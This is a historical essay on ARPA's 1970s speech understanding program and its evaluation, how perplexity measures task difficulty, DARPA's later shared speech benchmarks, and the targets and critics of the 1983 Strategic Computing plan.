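In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective in AI, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He thinks researchers too often build in human knowledge for a quick improvement, as if the computation available to them would never change. The study group is an exception, since it wrote its target for a computer 286 times as fast as the one HARPY later ran on.

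*The Bitter Lesson* uses DARPA's speech competition of the 1970s as one of its examples. Sutton writes that methods using human knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to newer statistical methods that did much more computation. The statistical methods were based on hidden Markov models, which are networks of probabilities like Dragon's.

In the 1976 test, HARPY did the least computation of the four systems. It had dropped Dragon's transition probabilities and relied on a grammar, pronunciations and junction rules written by people. HWIM did about 18 times as much computation and misunderstood more than half of its test sentences, although its grammar was much less restrictive.

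Sutton's contrast between knowledge and computation also fits HARPY poorly, because HARPY's knowledge reduced the computation it needed. Reddy called speech understanding one of the few examples in AI where adding knowledge made a system faster as well as more accurate. According to Kender's summary of Klatt's review, Klatt put the accuracy of HARPY's first acoustic stage at only 40 percent and concluded that the restrictive network mattered more.

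The earlier contest inside Carnegie-Mellon is better evidence for Sutton's argument. Dragon did more computation than Hearsay-I, relied less on specialized knowledge and was more accurate. HARPY, which used Dragon's network, also beat Hearsay-II, partly by searching more of the possibilities. This supports Sutton's view that search is one of the best uses of computation.

In 1976, though, more search was not always practical. HARPY matched only about 3 percent of its network's nodes, so an exhaustive search like Dragon's would have required about 33 times as much matching. If matching made up more than a third of HARPY's computation, an exhaustive search would have exceeded the 300 MIPSS limit. On a PDP-10, it could have increased the wait from four minutes to more than 45.

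The statistical approach that Sutton describes developed during the 1970s, but much of the work took place outside the contest. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM, which had no ARPA funding, built speech recognizers from hidden Markov models and used large amounts of recorded speech to estimate their probabilities. Sutton's account therefore describes how speech recognition developed over the following decades much better than it describes who won in 1976.

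## How the speech program was judged after 1976

HARPY met its target in September 1976, but ARPA did not fund a successor to the speech program. Lawrence Roberts had started the program against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, and according to the National Research Council he had intended to follow it with a second five-year project. The council also reports that people disagreed about the tests because nobody had settled at the start exactly how to run them. Some researchers and some of the agency's own managers thought the program had failed, and the agency ended it.

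About ten months before HARPY's demonstration, ARPA's managers had already decided not to continue the speech program, so the 1976 test was not the reason it ended.

### The decision before the test

On November 13, 1975, the speech contractors met possible users from the armed services and other government agencies in Washington. Major David Carlstrom, the Air Force officer who managed the speech program for ARPA, led the meeting. Science Applications, Inc., which organized the meeting, taped it and published the discussion in *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975).

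Carlstrom opened by saying that the program would end in another year and that ARPA would probably not fund speech research at the same level again. Late in the afternoon he said more bluntly that management had decided the work was not worth continuing, even if the final demonstrations "walked on water". ARPA had once hoped to hold the demonstrations before discussing a follow-on, perhaps with some money set aside for it. But according to Carlstrom, management now saw no sense in waiting for results in an area it did not think was important.

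He thought the decision could still change. In his view, the people involved were honest but short of money, and other parts of the Defense Department could get them to change their priorities by making a strong case. ARPA would find it much easier to defend two or three million dollars in Congress if five agencies were "screaming for this kind of technology". But the plans for fiscal year 1977 were already in place, so even a successful campaign would probably have left a gap.

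The test therefore cannot explain why ARPA first decided to stop, though a spectacular result might have helped reverse the decision. The dispute that the National Research Council describes probably gave doubtful managers another reason to keep that decision.

Carlstrom's remarks are much better evidence of when ARPA decided than of why. He was relaying his superiors' views and mentioned no technical objection to speech understanding. He also did not name the person who made the decision, though the final say would normally have belonged to George Heilmeier, ARPA's director since January 1975.

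### Heilmeier's questions

Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who had helped develop liquid crystal displays at RCA, expected research to have a military purpose that its sponsors could explain. In April 1975 Licklider, who had returned to run ARPA's computing office, warned AI researchers that the agency now preferred work with a military buyer ready to take it over. He said Heilmeier wanted solutions to problems such as reading Morse code through noise and picking out key words in a stream of speech. So Heilmeier was interested in speech, but in a form more useful for monitoring conversations than for giving a computer instructions.

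Heilmeier also became known for a list of questions he expected every research proposal to answer. DARPA still uses them. The table paraphrases the questions and gives the answers the speech program could have offered in November 1975.

| Heilmeier's question | The speech program's answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain language? | Let people question a computer in connected speech on one narrow subject |
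| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | They type, or they use recognizers that need a pause between words |
| What is new, and why should it work? | Programs use grammar and meaning to make up for unclear sounds |
| Who cares, and what difference would success make? | No armed service had a formal requirement for it |
| What are the risks? | The study group had seen only a "moderate chance of success" |
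| How much will it cost? | About $15 million |
| How long will it take? | Five years |
| What are the midterm and final exams? | A review in 1973 and an error limit for 1976, but no plan for the final test |

The study group had answered most of these questions in its 1971 report, almost four years before Heilmeier arrived. The program's weakest answers were about who needed the machine and how anyone would test it, and both caused trouble at the workshop.

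### What military users wanted

Bruno Beek, who managed speech research at the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, was the most persistent critic. He complained that research managers like him had "not gotten one thing out of the system so far", at least nothing they could show their own superiors. David Hodge of the Army added that in the program's first three years, practically none of its progress reports had reached the Defense Documentation Center, where other military laboratories would have looked for them.

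Beek also said the services had not asked for speech understanding because, in practice, technology determined military requirements. No service would write a requirement for speech understanding until researchers were fairly sure they could build it. But Carlstrom needed evidence of demand to get money for that research, so the research managers and ARPA were each waiting for the other.

The National Security Agency had a more basic difficulty. Its representative, Jack Boehm, compared the 1971 specifications with the nearest system his agency could use, and the agency's conditions were harder in almost every respect. The agency worked with noisy recordings and narrow communication channels. It also could not count on knowing the subject of a conversation, so a system would get almost no help from grammar or meaning. Boehm thought the agency would need complete grammars of English and other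 languages before it could use such help. He was more optimistic about finding individual words in continuous speech, and thought the research program had made a start on that.

Boehm's comparison shows how much the choice of task mattered. Knowledge of a narrow subject helps when a cooperative user asks about a stored file, but it is nearly useless when strangers talk about anything they like.

Other users had found that simpler machines met many of their needs. The Naval Training Equipment Center was using a commercial recognizer to teach radar controllers to guide aircraft in to land. It recognized about 45 phrases, plus some digits and other terms, and treated a whole phrase such as "slightly above glide path" as one word. Robert Breaux of the center reported 95 to 100 percent recognition and a response in about a quarter of a second. The stored patterns for "slightly above glide path"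 and "slightly below glide path" were almost the same, so the recognizer could confuse them. The training program reduced these errors by using information about the simulated flight to predict when each phrase was likely.

Donald Connolly of the Federal Aviation Administration also used isolated words. He estimated that about 2,000 controllers made 25 million keystrokes a day. His equipment recognized more than 95 percent of words, and often more than 99 percent, but he wanted connected speech because controllers might refuse to pause between words. Controllers also often typed information they had just radioed to a pilot, and a program that could follow the radio call would save them the typing.

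Commander Wherry of the Naval Air Development Center wanted researchers to demonstrate applications that already worked. Carlstrom agreed but worried about how his managers would react. When he first described speech understanding to them, some had replied that the Post Office had been doing it for years. Donald Christy, from a Navy electronics laboratory, had a similar worry. A very good demonstration could end the funding just as a poor one could, because sponsors might ask why researchers still needed research money for something they said they could already do.

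ARPA had made the teams' work harder by changing its demands late in the program. Carlstrom admitted that ARPA had told them to make their tasks more relevant to defense, look for a common task and develop better measurements, all while they were rushing to finish working systems. He thought the ships task at SDC and SRI was important for winning a budget but probably not for the research. ARPA was trying to make a program designed under an earlier director meet the new director's standards, and it spent some of the money on making those changes.

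### A final exam without a plan

With about a year left, Beek asked whether there would be a test plan and how many speakers it would include. Reddy expected five to ten, but there was no plan. Carlstrom thought he could probably write one, but he did not know when he would have time.

The discussion also showed how loosely some people read the 1971 specifications. Woods said that there was no such thing as a general American dialect and that the study group had known this. Beek described two kinds of speakers, the "sheep", whom machines recognized easily, and ordinary people, who caused many problems. Woods replied that sheep were acceptable for the five-year program. He argued that an employer could choose operators whose voices suited the machine, much as it might select them with an aptitude test. That was sensible for a control room, but it made the requirement for "many" speakers much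 easier to meet, because a team could leave out people its program did not understand.

The teams could have made their results comparable by sharing a task. June Shoup's group at the Speech Communications Research Laboratory had concluded that this was not feasible in the program's last year. Walker explained that everyone had seen the value of a common task, but that the teams had to absorb a 20 percent cut in funding. Each team had hoped to work on two tasks, and ARPA tried to make the second one common to all of them but abandoned the idea after the cut. At the planned rate of $3 million a year, a 20 percent cut would be $600,000, or 4 percent of the program's total cost.

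Carlstrom predicted that, because each team had defined its own task, critics would call the task trivial if the system did well and point to the errors if the task was hard. In 1976 critics called HARPY's task trivial and pointed to HWIM's errors.

Carlstrom also wanted a year set aside after the demonstrations to examine what the teams had built. He compared the program to a moon mission that had been too busy collecting rocks to study them. The system with the best overall score might not have the best parts, and a poor system might contain an excellent method for finding words.

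### The verdicts of 1977

The program's steering committee published its report in April 1977. According to Kender's summary, the committee declared the program a success and credited it with many technical advances. It attributed HARPY's accuracy to a grammar designed for the task and wrote that researchers now understood most of the difficulties of connected speech "rather well".

The committee knew the work thoroughly but was not independent. Mark Medress of Sperry Univac, one of the supporting contractors, edited the report. Its other members included Reddy, Woods, Walker and Barry Ritea of SDC, who had led or managed work on the competing systems, and Newell and Klatt, who had helped write the target in 1971. This hardly matters for HARPY's main figures, which anyone can compare with the specifications. It matters more for the broader claim of success, which depended on how worthwhile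 the target was.

Klatt's own review, published that December, was more critical. He agreed that HARPY had met or exceeded the specifications, but pointed out that they had not required a task relevant to real problems, an affordable system or a "habitable" language. A language is habitable if people can comfortably follow its rules while thinking about their work. If a grammar accepted "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" but not "Did those two write anything together?", a user would have to remember which form was allowed.

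HARPY could correctly recognize only the sentences in its network. If a quarter of what users said fell outside that network and HARPY misunderstood 5 percent of the rest, it would fail on about 29 percent of all sentences. The 1976 score did not measure this problem, which is a good reason not to treat 5 percent as the error rate an ordinary user would have experienced.

Klatt thought the program had succeeded by using grammar and meaning to simplify the problem, and had therefore contributed less to the science of speech. He still listed advances in twelve areas, including HARPY's beam search, Hearsay-II's blackboard and the use of branching factor in place of vocabulary size. He also proposed a future system that would combine acoustic processing like HARPY's with a richer grammar of the kind BBN had used.

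Holmes (1992), in *Natural Language Processing in Speech Understanding Systems*, reports an argument that the speech program's main contribution was to artificial intelligence, not speech science. Lowerre had built HARPY simply to recognize sentences accurately, but Newell used its design as the starting point for a theory of how people perceive speech.

ARPA and the armed services commissioned another review in July 1977, about ten months after the demonstration and well after ARPA's managers had decided what to do. Wayne Lea and Shoup visited the laboratories and sent a questionnaire to about 100 specialists. Late that year, in *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions*, Lea called the program's goals "substantially met". He thought the program had made so much progress with language that the main obstacle was once again the analysis of sounds.

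HARPY could identify sentences from poor acoustic evidence because its network left few alternatives. Lea thought this showed how much knowledge of language could do. Klatt's reading of the same facts is more convincing, because the method depended on having few alternatives, and most applications people described in 1975 would have had many more.

### Perplexity

The program's critics needed a way to measure how much a grammar helped. The branching factor partly did this, but it is an ordinary average, so a single long list of names can raise it sharply.

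Suppose a machine accepts four-word commands. The grammar allows only one word in each of the first three places and any of 100 names in the last. The branching factor is (1 + 1 + 1 + 100) ÷ 4, or about 26. The machine has only 100 possible commands to tell apart, so its task is easier than that figure suggests. If each of the four places allowed 26 words, there would be 456,976 possible commands.

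Perplexity avoids this distortion because it multiplies the choices. If all 100 four-word commands are equally likely, the perplexity is the fourth root of 100, or about 3.2. The task is then as uncertain as one with 3.2 equally likely words in each position.

Perplexity also takes account of how often people use each word. Suppose that four words can come next. One has a probability of 1/2, another 1/4 and the other two 1/8 each. Information theory measures the uncertainty of a word with probability *p* as log₂(1/*p*) bits, which gives 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits here. The average, weighted by how often each word occurs, is:

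½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits

The perplexity is 2 to the power of 1.75, or about 3.4. Four equally likely words would have a perplexity of 4, so knowing which words are common makes the next one slightly easier to predict.

IBM's researchers calculated the perplexity of HARPY's document retrieval task as about 4.5, although its branching factor was 33. At a perplexity of 4.5, a seven-word sentence is as uncertain as a choice among about 37,000 sentences, while a branching factor of 33 implies 43 billion. Comparing tasks by branching factor, such as HARPY's 33 against HWIM's 196, can therefore be badly misleading, and the size of the error in this case is unknown without a perplexity for HWIM's task.

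Kai-Fu Lee and his colleagues ran SPHINX, a later Carnegie-Mellon system, on one vocabulary with three different grammars, so its results show the effect of grammar especially clearly.

| Vocabulary | Perplexity | Words recognized correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 997 words | 997 (any word can follow any other) | 71% |
| 997 words | 60 | 94% |
| 997 words | 20 | 96% |

SPHINX made 29 errors per 100 words with the first grammar and four with the third. A sponsor who specified only a 1,000-word vocabulary could have received either error rate.

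### IBM's test on the Carnegie-Mellon task

At the 1975 workshop, Carlstrom and the contractors discussed IBM's competing approach. IBM wanted to build a typewriter that would take dictation, and relied on statistics about which words and sounds tend to follow one another. Reddy doubted that a program could choose among the last 10 or 20 candidates for a word from the speech signal alone, without knowledge of meaning. General statistics about English might help a little, he said, "but we don't know how much".

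IBM later tested its statistical recognizer on Carnegie-Mellon's document task. The recognizer got less than 1 percent of the words wrong, compared with HARPY's 3 percent. IBM had also tested it on two tasks of its own, so its researchers could show how easy the Carnegie-Mellon task was.

| Task | Vocabulary | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie-Mellon document retrieval | 1,011 | 4.5 |
| IBM's artificial "New Raleigh" language | 250 | 7.3 |
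| Sentences from patents on lasers | 1,000 | 24 |

By this measure, ARPA's 1,011-word task was easier than IBM's 250-word one. IBM's recognizer had a word error rate of about 9 percent on the laser patents, which had nearly the same vocabulary size as the Carnegie-Mellon task.

The comparison favors the statistical method but is unfair to HARPY. IBM's result came later, and IBM trained its recognizer on far more of a speaker's recorded speech than the 20 sentences HARPY needed. It was also slow. The National Research Council reports that an IBM program of the late 1970s with a 1,000-word vocabulary took about an hour to decode one sentence on a large System/370 computer. HARPY took about four minutes to decode a three-second sentence on an older machine.

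James Baker, who had built Dragon at Carnegie-Mellon, worked on that IBM program with Janet Baker after they finished their doctorates in 1975. They left IBM in 1979 and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. Ideas from the speech program therefore survived in industry while ARPA's large-scale funding was suspended.

### Shared evaluation from the mid-1980s

DARPA resumed large-scale funding for speech recognition in 1984, as part of Strategic Computing. This time it held yearly evaluations that all the teams shared. According to the National Research Council, DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed on methods and scoring rules in advance because of the dispute over the 1976 tests.

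The National Bureau of Standards, later renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran the tests. It had been interested in speech recognition since at least 1975. At the end of that year's workshop, when Carlstrom was looking for someone other than ARPA to support the field, the bureau's staff volunteered to host a public meeting. NASA's *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Applications* traces a later Navy and NASA workshop partly to the same discussion.

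In a shared evaluation, every team gets the same recordings and transcripts to develop its system. The organizers then send out new recordings, and each team returns what its program recognized. The bureau scores all the results with the same software.

The usual score was word error rate. The scoring program lines up the recognized words with a correct transcript, counts the wrong, missing and extra words, and divides the total by the number of words in the transcript. If a speaker says "show the ships in the Pacific" and the recognizer outputs "show ships in the big Pacific", it has left out "the" and added "big", so the error rate is 2 ÷ 6, or 33 percent.

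The first major task, Resource Management, consisted of questions about naval ships. Its vocabulary was again about 1,000 words, which makes it easy to compare with the 1976 test.

| | HARPY's test, 1976 | Resource Management, from 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Finding documents | Naval ships |
| Vocabulary | 1,011 words | About 1,000 words |
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 60 with the standard grammar |
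| Speakers | Five | 160 in the whole collection |
| Adjustment to the speaker | 20 sentences from each | Separate tests with and without it |
| Measure | Wrong database queries | Wrong, missing and extra words |
| Comparison | One other system on the same task | Every participating team |

The SPHINX results above come from this task. At a perplexity of 60, SPHINX got about 6 percent of the words wrong without adjusting to individual speakers. By the early 1990s the best systems had reduced this to below 4 percent. HARPY had a word error of 3 percent, but it had far fewer likely words to choose from and had heard each speaker beforehand.

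As the scores improved, DARPA moved to harder tasks. From 1992 the teams worked on newspaper text with vocabularies of 20,000 words or more and a perplexity of around 200. In 1994 the best system got 7.2 percent of the words wrong on sentences from business news. Someone who saw only the error rates might have thought the field was getting worse, so DARPA needed to report the difficulty of the task along with the score.

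According to the National Research Council, the tests also attracted groups that were not DARPA contractors, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI, and every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques. Critics thought that this narrowed the range of approaches and showed that DARPA was losing interest in basic research. They had a point, because a new method often performs badly at first, and a team facing a public ranking next year has a reason to improve its current system instead.

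### What DARPA corrected

Shared evaluation partly revived the recommendations of the 1971 report, in which Newell's study group had asked for public recordings, clear task descriptions and some form of cooperative evaluation. ARPA had let the teams proceed without most of this, but in the 1980s DARPA made it central to the work. The 1980s tasks also resembled the earlier ones, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and questions to a database.

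The new design corrected two serious faults. Teams used a standard grammar with a known perplexity, so they could no longer make the test easier by tightening their own grammars. An outside judge scored the results by criteria that everyone had agreed to before the test. These changes would have settled most of the dispute over HARPY.

In one respect, though, the first tests were a step backward. The study group had counted errors of meaning, but the tests used word error rate, which counts every mistake equally, whether the program misses "the" or the name of a ship. The 1989 Bell Laboratories paper *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* suggested that transcription might be impossible without some understanding of the message. But DARPA's teams quickly reduced word errors with statistical methods that had no explicit knowledge of meaning, so the simpler score was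 a good choice for measuring progress in recognition.

The Resource Management test did not show whether people could use the systems, because speakers read prepared sentences aloud and never had to find out which questions the grammar allowed. Klatt's complaint about habitable languages still applied. DARPA began to address it in 1990 with an air travel task, in which people planned a trip by asking their own questions. Their speech included hesitations and unexpected phrasing, and evaluators checked whether a system gave the right answer as well as whether it recognized the words. The task combined the study group's interest in meaning with the shared test that the first program had lacked.

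The regular schedule may have mattered as much as the scoring. The 1971 plan ended in a single set of demonstrations in 1976, and ARPA's managers settled the next year's budget before seeing them. With annual tests, a program manager could show recent progress whenever the budget came up, and one bad year did not have to decide the program's future. DARPA was still funding speech recognition in the late 1990s, although improving scores were probably not the only reason, since faster computers and commercial interest also made the funding easier to justify.

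## The targets of the Strategic Computing plan, 1983

DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984 as part of a much broader program. Its plan for the program, *Strategic Computing* (1983), set targets for machine vision, language, expert systems, new kinds of computer and the chips inside them, and tied them all to three military machines. DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million, 40 times the cost of the 1970s speech program.

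### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers with human-like intelligence. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and chips that held a whole processor. The United States led in nearly every part of computing, but Japanese companies had already overtaken American ones in memory chips.

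Japan's project alarmed Congress more than it alarmed DARPA. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, reports that the agency's leaders visited Japan and came back thinking the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. But Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford expert on AI, was warning Congress that Japan might take over the field. In April 1983 a senior congressional aide told Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, that the $50 million he wanted for the first year was too little. Cooper later admitted that he had used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with legislators.

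The Fifth Generation therefore helps explain how Strategic Computing got its funding, but it explains much less about the targets, which came out of a dispute inside DARPA.

### Kahn's technology and Cooper's applications

Robert Kahn took over the agency's computing office, which Licklider had opened in 1962, in 1979. He thought that chips, computer design and AI were ready for large advances after years of low funding. In September 1982 he proposed spending roughly $650 million to $730 million over six years, mostly on general abilities that many later systems could share, such as understanding speech and images. He expected only one or two specific military uses to make much progress in that time.

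Cooper had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. He agreed with Kahn about the technology, but he wanted to tell Congress what the money would buy, by when, and how anyone would measure progress. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, people in Washington did not consider Kahn's version sellable. Kahn replied that nobody can schedule discoveries. He liked to compare the work to the Lewis and Clark expedition, whose leaders would have had no reason to go if they could have said beforehand what they would find.

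Kahn's objection was strongest for machine vision, where researchers did not yet know which methods would work outdoors, and weaker for chips, where manufacturers could extrapolate from years of fairly steady improvement. Cooper also had a practical point. ARPA's managers had dropped the speech program in 1975 partly because no armed service was asking for its results.

Kahn compromised somewhat in a second draft in May 1983, which included military applications and more figures. Speech systems would understand 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a very noisy place such as a cockpit. Another system would identify military hardware a mile away with 90 percent accuracy. But Kahn set no dates for these AI goals.

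That September, while Kahn was in the hospital for surgery, Cooper had Lynn Conway rewrite the plan. Conway was a computer scientist who had just joined DARPA from Xerox. Her team reversed the order of the argument. Kahn had started with better chips, which would allow better computers, then better AI, and eventually uses that nobody could yet specify. In the new version, which followed an approach DARPA called "pull", military applications determined what the AI had to do, the AI determined which computers were needed, and the computers determined the chips.

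Kahn found the new text inflammatory but agreed to supply its timelines as long as the report named no authors. He asked specialists around the country, most of them researchers DARPA already supported, what their fields could achieve in five or ten years with enough money. Roland and Shiman write that he told them to be ambitious without promising the impossible. As in 1971, many of the people who set the targets could expect to receive the funding.

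The plan's budget was closer to Kahn's view than its argument was. Of the $295 million planned for the first three years, 54 percent was for the technology itself and only 16 percent for the military applications, although DARPA expected the applications to cost much more in the late 1980s. President Reagan signed the law that funded the program in December 1983.

### Three applications with dated milestones

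DARPA chose one application for each of the main armed services. Each application had to demand an "aggressive but feasible" level of performance and test the technology at a realistic scale, since methods that worked in small laboratory demonstrations might fail on larger problems. Lighthill had raised the same doubt about AI ten years earlier.

All three applications needed expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as rules. A driving rule, for example, might be to steer left if an obstacle blocks the road and the ground to the left is flat. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules on average and applied, or "fired", 50 to 100 rules a second.

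| Application | What it would do | Other abilities it needed | Expert systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Drive itself up to 50 km across country, at up to 60 km/h, and report what it found | Vision | 6,500 rules, firing 7,000 times a second |
| Pilot's associate | Monitor a fighter aircraft, handle routine tasks and advise the pilot | Speech in a noisy cockpit | Several thousand rules just to monitor the basic flight systems, running about 100 times faster than existing ones |
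| Naval battle management | Forecast enemy actions, suggest and simulate responses, and write up the plan the commander chose | Speech and written English | 20,000 rules |

The vehicle needed about three times as many rules as an average expert system, but it had to fire them at least 70 times as fast. For expert systems in general, DARPA wanted 30,000 rules by the end of the program. It also wanted them to run simulations at up to five times real time, so that a commander could see 100 seconds of a battle in 20 seconds.

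The plan gave vision and speech their own milestones, by fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | Vision | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Recognize simple terrain and crude objects | 100 words from one known speaker, in severe noise |
| 1988 | Match landmarks to a map in simple terrain | Sentences using 1,000 words, with moderate limits on grammar, adapting to each speaker, in low noise |
| 1989 | – | Connected speech using 200 words, from any speaker, with a strict grammar, in severe noise |
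| 1990 | Recognize landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | – |
| 1992 | Carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings | Sentences using 10,000 words, from any speaker, with natural grammar, in moderate noise |

The final plan lowered one of Kahn's figures. His draft set an undated target of 500 words in a very noisy place, while the final plan set a milestone of only 200 words, with a strict grammar, for 1989.

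The speech milestones specified noise, stress and speakers more carefully than the 1971 specifications had, but they did not include an error rate. The 1971 study group had set a limit of 10 percent on misunderstood sentences, while a system that got every third word wrong could arguably have met the 1983 milestones. The natural language milestones did require one program to find relevant information in military text with at least 95 percent accuracy.

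The milestone for 1988 was again unclear about the grammar, which it called "moderate" without stating a perplexity. In 1976, HARPY had come close to this milestone by handling 1,011 words after hearing 20 sentences from each speaker. It had already met the milestone if its very restrictive grammar counts as "moderate", but the plan's wording is too vague to tell.

The vision milestones were even vaguer. A chart in the plan described simple terrain as smooth ground with few obstacles, and complex terrain as rough ground with many. The milestones did not specify what share of obstacles a vehicle could fail to detect, although missing one rock in ten is very different from missing one in ten thousand.

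DARPA promised a detailed evaluation plan for each part of the program. Engineers would test chips against their specifications, run the same benchmark programs on competing computers, and judge vision and speech systems by what the applications required. For the pilot's associate, evaluators would compare pilots flying with and without it on instrumented combat ranges. This was a good test because it measured whether the machine helped its user, which the 1976 speech test had not done.

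### Faster computers as a target

The 1971 study group assumed a 100 MIPS computer when it set its target, but no team had to build one. Strategic Computing had to deliver both the fast computer and the program that ran on it, because a vehicle moving at 60 km/h cannot take several minutes to interpret each picture.

The plan's targets required far more computing power than conventional computers had. DARPA put the most powerful of these at 30 to 40 MIPS and estimated that the vehicle's vision would need 10,000 to 100,000 MIPS. Understanding speech with a 10,000-word vocabulary would take about 20,000 MIPS. The system had to keep up with the speaker, so it would use about 700 times as much computation per second of speech as HARPY had.

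Waiting for better chips would have taken too long. According to the plan, faster circuits were speeding up ordinary computers by at most 20 to 30 percent a year. At that rate, going from 100 million operations a second to a trillion, the plan's most demanding figure for vision, would have taken 35 to 50 years.

DARPA's solution was parallel processing, in which many processors work on parts of a problem at the same time. This suits the first stage of vision well. To find the edge of a road, a program looks for places where neighboring points in the image differ sharply in brightness, so each processor can search its own patch of the image. The later stages, such as deciding whether two edges belong to a road or a ditch, are harder to divide because they depend on the whole scene.

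Work that cannot be divided among processors limits how much extra processors can help. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one processor, and 5 of those seconds go on such work. With 1,000 processors, the other 95 seconds shrink to about a tenth of a second, but the program still takes just over 5 seconds, so it runs only about 20 times as fast. DARPA was aware of the problem and wrote that, for a prototype, knowing the speedup from using 100 processors instead of one was more important than knowing the machine's top speed.

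The target for signal processing was a billion operations a second by 1986 and a trillion by the end of the decade. DARPA wanted machines with 1,000 processors for more general work. It planned to build six to eight prototypes, compare them and continue with the best two or three. This was a sensible precaution, since hardly anyone had experience with large parallel computers.

The computers also had to fit in the vehicle. DARPA set upper limits of 6 to 15 cubic feet, 200 to 500 pounds and one kilowatt of power, including cooling. It estimated that meeting these limits meant cutting size, weight and power by a factor of 10 to 10,000. Some vehicles would also need 100 billion bits of memory, or about 12 gigabytes, in a few cubic feet. The largest disk systems of the time held about one gigabyte and were too bulky to take into the field.

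### From the vehicle back to the processor

The targets depended closely on one another. To scout an area 50 km away, for example, the vehicle had to determine its position, which required vision software that could match landmarks to a map. The plan scheduled this capability for simple terrain by 1988 and complex terrain by 1990, before full reconnaissance in 1992.

The vision software in turn needed a much faster processor. A university's experimental robot could already find its way along a corridor with obstacles, but it had to reanalyze the scene after every meter, which took 15 minutes. At that pace, a 50 km journey would take about 17 months. At 60 km/h, the vehicle covers a meter in 0.06 seconds, so it would need to do the same analysis 15,000 times as fast. It would also have to interpret open country, which is harder than interpreting a corridor.

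DARPA was unsure how fast the processor had to be. The plan's section on the vehicle gave 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second for its vision, while the section on vision gave a trillion operations a second for the vehicle's long-range goals. A processor could therefore meet the first requirement and miss the second by a factor of 100. The vision section also called for a millionfold improvement, although a trillion is only 10,000 times the 100 million it gave for existing machines. The millionfold figure may instead be based on the computers AI researchers actually used, which ran at little more than 1 MIPS.

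The processor depended on work at lower levels of the plan, including dense chips that used little power, a quick way to manufacture new designs, and programming languages for parallel machines. Vision researchers also had to rewrite their methods so that many processors could share the work, and they could not properly test the new methods until they had a parallel machine.

If the trillion-operation processor arrived on time but ran at only a tenth of its planned speed, a vision program that needed the full speed would leave the vehicle with three options. It could slow down to 6 km/h, making a 50 km trip take more than eight hours instead of 50 minutes. It could keep its speed and analyze the scene every ten meters, but then it might not detect a ditch in time. Or it could use simpler software and stay on easier ground. Each option would miss part of the target, even if the vision researchers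 and the vehicle's builders had done everything asked of them.

If the processor arrived two years late, vision researchers would have two years less to test their programs at full speed before the reconnaissance milestone. The delay would also make navigation worse, because the navigation system used landmarks to correct its estimate of the vehicle's position.

Linking the targets also made overall success less likely. If the vehicle needed five independent advances and each had an 80 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance of all five arriving on time would be about 33 percent. The 1971 speech target also involved difficult parts, but a single team could make up for weakness in one part with strength in another. In Strategic Computing, different contractors handled the vehicle, the vision software and the processor.

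Roland and Shiman point out a dilemma that the plan did not clearly resolve. Application managers had to start designing before the new technology existed. If they could count on it arriving on schedule, the research could hardly be very ambitious. If they could not, they needed existing technology as a backup, and the application would then no longer drive the research.

### Objections before the results

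The best-known critics were Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of an electronic discussion at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto and formally organized in March 1983. They objected that researchers working on chips or software would be helping to build "killer robots", and that nobody should give a machine the power to make life-and-death decisions. They asked how a vehicle would recognize friendly troops, or women and children in its path. Severo Ornstein, one of the group's leading members, said that AI had a history of false promises. He, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman also wrote an assessment of the plan, which appeared in the magazine Computers and People (1985).

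Their fear had some basis in the text. DARPA meant the land vehicle for reconnaissance, but it listed weapons delivery among the missions such vehicles could support and wrote of autonomous vehicles capable of attack. The other two applications left the main decisions to people. The pilot's associate would help the pilot, and the battle management system would give a commander options to choose from.

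The most basic disagreement between DARPA and its critics was about how computers would behave in unexpected situations. DARPA gave the example of a radar that had failed in a recent conflict. Four enemy aircraft approached together and then split up. The radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it had lost all four, and correcting the program took several days. DARPA concluded that armed forces needed more intelligent computers, such as expert systems, which could explain their reasoning and had rules that people could change quickly.

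The critics could draw the opposite conclusion from the same example, since the radar's designers had not foreseen a simple maneuver and the people writing 6,500 rules would also overlook things. DARPA's answer was fairly good for battle management, where an officer could read the explanation and reject the advice, but much weaker for an unmanned vehicle, which would act before anyone could read its explanation.

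Many critics also connected the plan with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defense program that President Reagan announced in March 1983. The names were similar, Cooper had chosen both, and the 1983 plan said that missile defense would have to rely almost completely on automated systems. Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked Cooper whether a president would have time to approve the use of such a system. He dismissed the question as hypothetical, which did not reassure the critics. According to Roland and Shiman, Cooper privately did not believe that missile defense would work in his lifetime, and he moved much of DARPA's research on it into a separate office.

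Emma Rothschild of MIT also criticized the program, in an article that used it as an example of misdirected economic policy. *Strategic Computing in the New York Review of Books* (Newman, 1984) drew other computer scientists' attention to her article. DARPA expected large benefits for civilian industry, from car factories to home electronics, but it gave no figures for them, so nobody could check the claim later.

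Some computer researchers worried that the new money would go to the same few laboratories as before. Cooper replied that most contracts would be open to competition. The plan made an exception for the most advanced AI research, for which DARPA would choose contractors itself on expert advice.

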